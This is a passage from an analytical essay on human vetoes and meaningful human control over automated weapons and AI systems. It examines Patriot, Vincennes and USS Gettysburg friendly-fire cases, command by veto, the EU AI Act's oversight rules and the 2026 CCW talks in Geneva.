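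These accounts describe a crew that chose to fire, whereas Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little in practice. A crew with one minute, no outside information and no training in questioning the computer would probably approve whatever it recommended. In that case, requiring the crew's approval before firing is no safer than only letting them stop the system from firing.

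Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

### A second look that fired the missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. After that, the system was not supposed to be able to fire until someone made a launcher ready, but this safeguard failed on 2 April.

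1. A battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, not to begin one.
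3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot.
4. As the interceptor approached the expected position of the ballistic missile, it switched on its own seeker. The seeker found an F/A-18 flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The missile struck it and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

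Putting the launchers on standby turned a veto that could only stop a shot into something close to required approval. But in automatic mode, preparing a launcher also approved the shot. The director's order settled a choice between two options, so it counts as one bit, just as a considered approval would have, even though he didn't know he was deciding whether to fire.

The Army's board of inquiry found that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch, and it recommended a formal reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, in units that encouraged them to trust the system, and Hawley doubts they knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

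Hawley is persuasive about the order, since a director who thinks he has only prepared a launcher is not watching for a reason to abort a missile. He is less persuasive about the evidence, because although hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were, he doesn't say what the board relied on or why the director could not have used it. Even if the board was right, a reprimand would not have fixed a control that combined preparation with approval.

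The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This made refusal the default, and the Patriots launched nothing more during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorisation, and that luckily no more came.

### What the count of mistakes measures

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. He describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the battery mistook the Tornado for another kind of missile. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. He includes the F-16 incident, but no Patriot fired at that aircraft. Adding that incident to both of Hawley's figures gives Ding's.

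Neither percentage is a miss rate, because calculating one requires knowing how often crews recognised a friendly aircraft and held fire. Letting two shots through would be a miss rate of 2% if crews had held fire 98 times, and 100% if they had never done so. Successful vetoes leave no wreckage and seldom lead to an inquiry. There may have been many, since Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them.

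About one in five or six of the shots that went ahead was aimed at a mistaken target, compared with one ruinous plan in 1,000 in the thousand-plan example. A reviewer facing an error rate that high should be far more suspicious than the Patriot crews were.

### Training or software

Hawley wants crews with deeper expertise, who have practised on difficult cases and know when to distrust the computer. The Army's training had consisted largely of rote drills. After the 2003 losses, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, as the laboratory studies of rare targets would suggest.

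The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it hasn't lengthened the training much, and operators still move on before they become proficient. When tests of new software depart from the script, crews still make mistakes like those of 2003.

Ding places the main cause much earlier, in the way the military buys software. The Patriot's contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system. Soldiers try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army issued the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

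Well before the war, exercises had revealed the Patriot's weakness at identifying friendly aircraft. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

Hawley and Ding both criticise the waterfall process, and Ding cites Hawley repeatedly, but they differ over how much a better crew could have done. Ding thinks that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is plausible for the Tornado, where the crew had one minute and no IFF signal, but less so for the F/A-18, where a director who knew the system thoroughly might have realised that making a launcher ready would fire it. Better software could also have separated those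 two commands, though Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee the ghost tracks.

His account of an earlier disaster is stronger. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks targets and controls weapons, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

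The display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued fiercely with his boss for such an indicator. The crew's mistake may also have arisen because Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone, and a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere took over the old number. Crew members who looked up the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft.

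Navy investigators blamed human error, including stress. But stress was predictable in combat, and a display that requires mental arithmetic under fire makes errors more likely. The veto can therefore fail when operators underuse a machine's correct information, as well as when they trust its mistakes too much.

### Command by veto

Navies had adopted a stop-only veto between officers decades before the Patriot. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, dates "command by veto" to the period from the Second World War to the 1950s. Radar produced more information than a commander could follow from the bridge, so the US Navy set up a separate room, the combat information centre, to combine it. Aircraft and guided weapons then made battles so fast that no commander could stay informed and available around the clock. Commanders began to let trained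 officers make decisions for them, usually about weapons, and intervened only to change or stop a decision.

Under the American doctrine of command by negation, a subordinate who announces an intention within the commander's hearing, including by radio, may assume approval unless the commander overrules it. *JP 3-32*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's publication on maritime operations, instructs subordinates to take the required action without delay and keep the senior officer informed.

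Command by veto suits defensive actions that officers have planned in advance, because an incoming missile can travel miles during a few seconds of hesitation. It also depends on the commander and the subordinate understanding the situation in the same way. Navies require the commander's approval for slower decisions. On Australian ships, for example, the captain never delegates the launch of long-range strike weapons to a warfare officer.

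Crews can likewise program Aegis to fire at anything that meets set criteria unless someone intervenes, or to wait at certain points for a person to act.

The weak point of command by veto is that the subordinate goes ahead whether the commander's silence means agreement or inattention.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. One of the escorts, the USS Gettysburg, was in charge of air defence for the carrier group. In December 2025 the US Navy released its investigation of the friendly-fire incident, with many passages blacked out. The times below are in UTC for 21 December 2024 and come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

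- At around 5 p.m., the carrier launched air strikes on Yemen.
- From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Link 16 was down. This is the data network that connects the ships and jets.
- The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, was surprised and called his superiors to express concern.
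- As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the Gettysburg thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's displays labelled two approaching F/A-18s "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.
- Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of them. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.
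- At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

The battle watch captain had the power to stop the firing but gave no order to do so for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Both missiles were in the air within about a minute, so an order in the third or fourth minute would have been too late for either jet. But nobody knew then that there would be no more launches. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18, and if the ship had gone on to fire at it, an earlier order might have been the only thing that could have saved it.

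The ship fired in two of the three engagements but not at the third jet, and published accounts of the investigation don't explain why.

Two safeguards failed that night. The captain actively decided to engage, rather than merely failing to stop a launch. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The strike group could countermand the engagement but did not do so in time. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

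### Human and technical failures

Many of the human failures came before the shooting. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when the jets would return or by what route. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting partly to a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough.

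Equipment failed as well. Besides the interruptions to Link 16, the Gettysburg's IFF system had been faulty for weeks, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was malfunctioning. The ship had also reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, a normal precaution that came at a bad time. The Aviationist lists these malfunctions but reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. The Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too, and spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis.

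The most dangerous failure happened just after the watch changed. The new team didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working, so they misread the lack of a signal from it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unknown track has a 10% chance of being hostile, and that a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft. A missile never replies, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and it raises the chance that the track is hostile to about 85%. If the system is broken, silence is equally likely from both, and the chance stays at 10%. Someone who thinks a broken system is working will therefore put the chance at 85% when it is still 10%. Telling the new watch about the fault could have been worth as much as repairing it.

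The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. The investigation held him responsible but also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, wrote that he too had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. Blaming only Hodges, who made the last decision, would leave these other failures uncorrected. If any one of these people could have prevented the loss, each of them made the whole difference to it, as Alice and Bob each did to their joint project.

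In March 2026, F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait, and press reports have blamed a fighter pilot. If the reports are right, the pilot misidentified friendly aircraft and fired without an automatic mode, so automation can't be the only cause of such losses.

### Comparison with the nuclear alarms

An aircraft with no IFF signal looked hostile, so a technical fault could push an air-defence crew towards firing. Missing data had the opposite effect in the nuclear cases. When officers received a warning but the sensors showed nothing, the lack of a detection was evidence against an attack and gave them a reason to hold back.

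The two records are also biased in opposite directions. The surviving histories of nuclear alarms contain only successful vetoes, whereas inquiries into air defence usually follow a shootdown and so describe failures. The real difference in reliability is therefore probably smaller than it appears from these cases.

The cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The Vincennes case shows that a few minutes and correct data are not enough if the crew misreads the data. Extra layers of review also do little good when the higher layer reacts more slowly than the weapon, as happened with the Gettysburg.

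| Case | Time available | Default | Independent information | Layers of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988: airliner shot down | About four minutes | No shot until the crew decided to fire | Correct altitude data, which the crew misread | The ship's crew |
| Tornado, 2003: shot down | About one minute | Disputed: officials describe a decision by the crew, Hawley blames automatic mode | No IFF signal, and apparently no normal links to other units | The battery's crew |
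| F/A-18, 2003: shot down | Very short, as for any ballistic missile | Fire as soon as a launcher was ready | Disputed: the Army board thought there was enough to abort | Battalion director and batteries |
| Gettysburg, 2024: one jet shot down, one missed | About a minute from the first missile to the second | Captain's approval on the ship, stop-only veto above it | Friendly tracks visible to the strike group, but faulty IFF on the ship | Watch team, captain and strike group |
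| NORAD, November 1979: alarm rejected | Minutes; officers judged it false in under six | No nuclear launch without approval | Satellites and radars that showed no attack | Duty officers, senior officers, then the president |
| Faulty chip, June 1980: alarms rejected | Minutes; officers recognised the first error in two or three | No nuclear launch without approval | Sensor data that reached officers by another route | Duty officers, senior officers, then the president |
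| Petrov, 1983: alarm rejected | Minutes | No nuclear launch without approval | Ground radars that had not confirmed the launches | Petrov, at least three higher levels, then the leadership |

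## Meaningful human control and the veto

In each of the air-defence accidents, someone had the power to prevent the shot. Since 2013, governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued about when such a power amounts to control. The standard they have developed, meaningful human control, requires human involvement to be informed, timely and effective, not merely formal. Whether a veto meets this standard depends on the version used and on what the person with the veto knows.

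### Informed approval

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, as Bode and Watts (2021) recount in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems. In a 2013 briefing, the organisation set out three requirements. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results.

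The second requirement rules out a stop-only veto, because staying silent isn't a positive action. Required approval can meet all three requirements, as when an officer studies live footage of an isolated military radar, knows how far the blast will reach and then approves the strike. The Patriot director whose order fired a missile in April 2003 also took a positive action, but he failed the first requirement because he didn't know what the order would do.

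In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed conditions that more existing weapons would meet. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

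These conditions don't require a decision about each shot, so a stop-only veto can satisfy them. Suppose missiles are approaching a ship, and the captain checks that no friendly aircraft are within range before switching the ship's defensive gun to automatic. The crew has trained with the gun and can stop it. The captain has made an informed decision to use the weapon, even though nobody approves each burst. The same arrangement fails the conditions if nobody has told the crew that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft is broken, as happened on the USS Gettysburg.

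The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as one attack. If the gun fires at 20 missiles, Article 36's version requires 20 positive actions if each is a separate attack, but only one if switching the gun on starts a single attack. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can carry 20 times as many bits as one, but a captain who switches the gun on with a clear view of an empty sky may still have better control than an operator who approves 20 blips on a screen.

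### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave an account of such control that doesn't mention a veto. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if their decisions respond to reasons and are genuinely their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions.

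The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. One way to test this is to change the facts and see whether the system's behaviour changes with them. The officers who handled the false alarm of June 1980 pass, because their verdict depended on what the sensors showed. A user who approves every request from a coding agent fails, because a dangerous command would go ahead as readily as a harmless one. A reviewer who rejects everything also fails. The covariance between verdicts and value is a rough measure of how much tracking a veto adds, and it was zero for both of these reviewers in the thousand-plan example.

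A system can also track human reasons when no one can veto its actions. An airbag inflates within about 50 milliseconds of a crash, too fast for anyone to intervene, but it still tracks the reason people fitted it, which is to protect the people in the car. An airbag that inflated whenever the car hit a pothole would not track that reason.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. For example, a doctor may be able to overrule a program that recommends drug doses. If the doctor has learned where the program goes wrong and accepts responsibility for the prescription, the arrangement meets the condition. If the doctor signs for a recommendation that only the supplier's engineers understand, and the supplier's contract disclaims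 responsibility for treatment, the arrangement fails because nobody both understands the program and accepts responsibility for its effects.

Tracking is harder to apply when people want different things, because a system can respond closely to someone's wishes without serving them. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, the default was 0, the veto holder's ideal was 3, and the proposer offered 6. If the veto holder's ideal rose to 4, the offer would rise to 8. The outcome would move twice as far as the ideal but end up 4 units from it instead of 3.

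Someone therefore has to say whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, order reasons by how directly they bear on what the system does. In a partly automated car, a driver's intention to overtake bears directly on the car's behaviour, while society's interest in safe roads bears on it less directly. This ordering helps to describe a conflict between the two but doesn't settle it. A car that lets its driver veto the speed limit puts the driver's reasons ahead of everyone else's.

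### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are abstract and hard for engineers to test for. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) turned them into four properties that designers can work towards, using automated vehicles and hiring software as their main examples. The cases in the table apply each property to a veto.

| Property | A veto that passes | A veto that fails |
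|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, including moral limits, and stays within them | A supervisor can stop a delivery robot that never enters school grounds | The robot may go anywhere, and the supervisor has to stop it when a child appears |
| People and the system have accurate enough models of each other | A car checks that its driver is watching the road before relying on the driver to intervene | A driver believes the car brakes for pedestrians when it doesn't |
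| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | A recruiter who answers for unfair rejections has time to read applications and can change the ranking | The recruiter answers for them but has 30 seconds per applicant and can't change the ranking without permission |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible | A record shows who approved each payment and what they saw | Five employees approve payments through one shared account |

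The first property matters most when the reviewer is likely to miss things. If the robot never enters school grounds, children there are safe from it even when the supervisor isn't paying attention. In the formula for the whole review, such limits reduce the share of proposals that are disastrous, whereas a better supervisor only reduces the chance of approving one.

The third property is useful because an organisation can check it before anything goes wrong. The organisation can compare the time a reviewer has with the time the work takes, and find out what happens to reviewers who say no. It can satisfy the property by giving the person either more power or less of the blame.

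### What official rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and doesn't mean that a person must control the weapon by hand.

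Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. One exception is a supervised weapon that defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as it selects equipment rather than people as targets. The Pentagon therefore applies less scrutiny to a weapon whose operator can only stop it when the weapon's task is narrow and defensive.

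In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A veto would protect a surrendering soldier only if someone was watching, recognized the surrender and could stop the weapon in time.

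The ICRC would also restrict other autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without this limit, in its example, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried soldiers but had since returned to civilian use.

Suppose that 2% of the targets a weapon picks are unlawful, and that restricting it to tanks and warships cuts this to 0.2%. Without the restriction, a supervisor would have to veto nine in ten unlawful targets to achieve the same reduction. The restriction also works when the supervisor is asleep or has lost contact with the weapon.

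At a meeting in September 2026, the ICRC's delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. By this standard, a veto is one of several means of control, and it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

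The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to writing a veto into law, though it doesn't apply to systems exclusively for military use. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and policing. These must be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system with a button or similar means. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias.

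A stop button alone is therefore not enough. The article also requires the system to halt in a safe state, which matters because the value of stopping depends on the default outcome. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause the accident its passenger was trying to prevent.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Sah and Stiglitz called this kind of arrangement a hierarchy. The second check helps less if both people look at the same blurred photograph, because they will often make the same mistake. The EU or its member states can exempt police and border agencies if they consider the rule disproportionate.

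In Clark's terms, Article 14 secures the capacity to intervene but does much less to secure the propensity. People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it, and the article sets no maximum miss rate. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for systems such as hiring software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest.

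### Geneva, 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In September 2026 a group of government experts ended three years of work with a report they all accepted.

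The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition depends on what the weapon can do. In the closing session, the chair put on record that the weapon's purpose and primary function make no difference, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon with an off switch is therefore still covered if it can attack when nobody uses the switch. The chair distinguished between a particular formation of targets that officers have identified themselves and a general class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses from such a class remains covered.

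Aurel Sari points out in the EJIL: Talk! analysis that the definition may cover a loose network of sensors, computers and launchers. The sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say beforehand which combination counts as the weapon. This also complicates a veto, because the person who can stop the launcher may not know where the proposal to fire came from.

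The draft that governments considered at the start of the final session required human judgement and control, and spelled out what this involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the main measures:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether using it is legal and ethical.
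- Its users restrict the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- Only a person can change its targets and mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

The last measure is a stop-only veto, and the others are meant to make an attack acceptable even if nobody uses it.

During the session, the wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must keep control of the weapon while it operates. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" to apply to both terms. Bangladesh's delegate warned that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural.

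A further proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The final report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the requirement doesn't demand constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use or create a new legal standard.

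The report is therefore weak evidence that governments agree on what control requires. Russia accepted it but maintained that each state should choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the final session, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had criticised a draft for not making clear that a lack of human control was a reason to prohibit a weapon.

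The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Governments gave the experts two years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be a binding treaty or a set of recommendations. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed such a mandate, according to news reports collected in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator.

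### The person who takes the blame

All these standards assume that putting a person in charge makes a system safer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that it can instead protect the system's makers and the technology's reputation, because the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

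One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. Automation had left them with little practice at this. They stalled the aircraft, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, which gave her a stop-only veto. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number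 of operators in each car from two to one.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had chosen a design that relied on one person to watch for a rare emergency, which people do badly.

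The case shows a weakness in the tracing condition. A company can satisfy the condition on paper by training one employee, explaining the system's limitations and having the employee sign a form accepting responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property is a better safeguard because it also requires the employee to have enough ability and authority to justify the blame.

### Oversight rules that make bad systems acceptable

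Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader criticism, based on a review of 41 policies from around the world. People generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer complaints about one by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

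The example of the thousand plans shows how much harm the second flaw could do. Suppose a regulator would forbid the system if nobody reviewed its plans but allows it once the operator appoints a reviewer. The reviewer catches 90% of ruinous plans and makes no other mistakes. The ruinous plans that get through lose an average of 100 units per plan proposed, while the harmless plans gain half a unit. Because the oversight rule led the regulator to allow the system, it has made everyone worse off by an average of 99.5 units per plan proposed.

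If the operator would have run the system anyway, the same reviewer saves 900 units per plan. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where people accept a system only because they were promised oversight, and weaker where the system is already in use and nobody is likely to remove it.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This moves the most important veto from the employee who handles each case to the people who decide whether to use the system at all. They have more time and can look at the system's whole record, though they may be just as reluctant to refuse something that an agency has already paid for.

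### Control that has become nominal

Bode and Watts found that the problem Green feared in government offices had occurred in air defence. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined several that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators can't deliberate properly because the systems are too fast and complicated. And as machines have taken over more tasks, militaries have come to expect less of the people supervising them.

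The second process could weaken any future treaty. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air-defence systems, and diplomats often treat these as unproblematic. If a crew with a few seconds to press a stop button counts as being in control of these systems, governments may accept the same arrangement for other weapons, and everyday practice would then set the standard before negotiators did.

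Bode and Watts set three conditions for an operator to have meaningful control in a specific attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, and must understand the situation well enough to judge the target. The operator must also be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. They add that the operator should "of course" also be able to abort the attack, so they regard a veto as necessary but far from sufficient. They want international law to prohibit weapons that make the three conditions impossible to meet.

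The cases were chosen from accidents, so they can't show how often operators lack control. But the argument about falling expectations doesn't depend on the accident rate, because a practice can become normal whether or not it often goes wrong.

### When the power to abort may be enough

Defenders of simpler controls reply that there is no time for the deliberation critics ask for. If an officer has to study each incoming missile before approving a shot, some missiles will get through, and people on the ship will die because of a rule meant to protect life.

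The strength of this reply depends on how many extra missiles get through because of the delay. Suppose a missile that gets through kills ten people on average and a mistaken shot kills an aircraft's crew of two. If waiting for approval lets through an extra 20% of missiles, an average of two more people die for every missile fired at the ship. A stop-only veto is then better if it causes fewer than one additional mistaken shot per missile. If waiting lets through only an extra 1%, the stop-only veto is better if it causes fewer than one additional mistaken shot for every 20 missiles.

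Narrow tasks also leave less for a person to judge. A gun that fires only at small, fast objects heading straight for a ship in open water rarely has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Pentagon's exception for defensive systems reflects this reasoning, which is persuasive as long as the task stays narrow but much less so when the military uses the same system in crowded airspace, where an object heading towards the ship may be a friendly aircraft returning.

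Singapore's objection is also a problem for this defence. If a person can't intervene meaningfully within seconds, the power to abort in that time is nearly worthless, so it can't be what makes the weapon acceptable. The useful decisions come earlier, when someone chooses where to use the weapon, what it may fire at and when to switch it off. Israel's delegate made a similar point in Geneva, listing design, operating limits, mission planning and activation as ways to exercise human judgement. A captain who switches the gun to automatic only after clearing the airspace can have meaningful control without using the stop button, while one who leaves it on all day and relies on the button probably lacks it.
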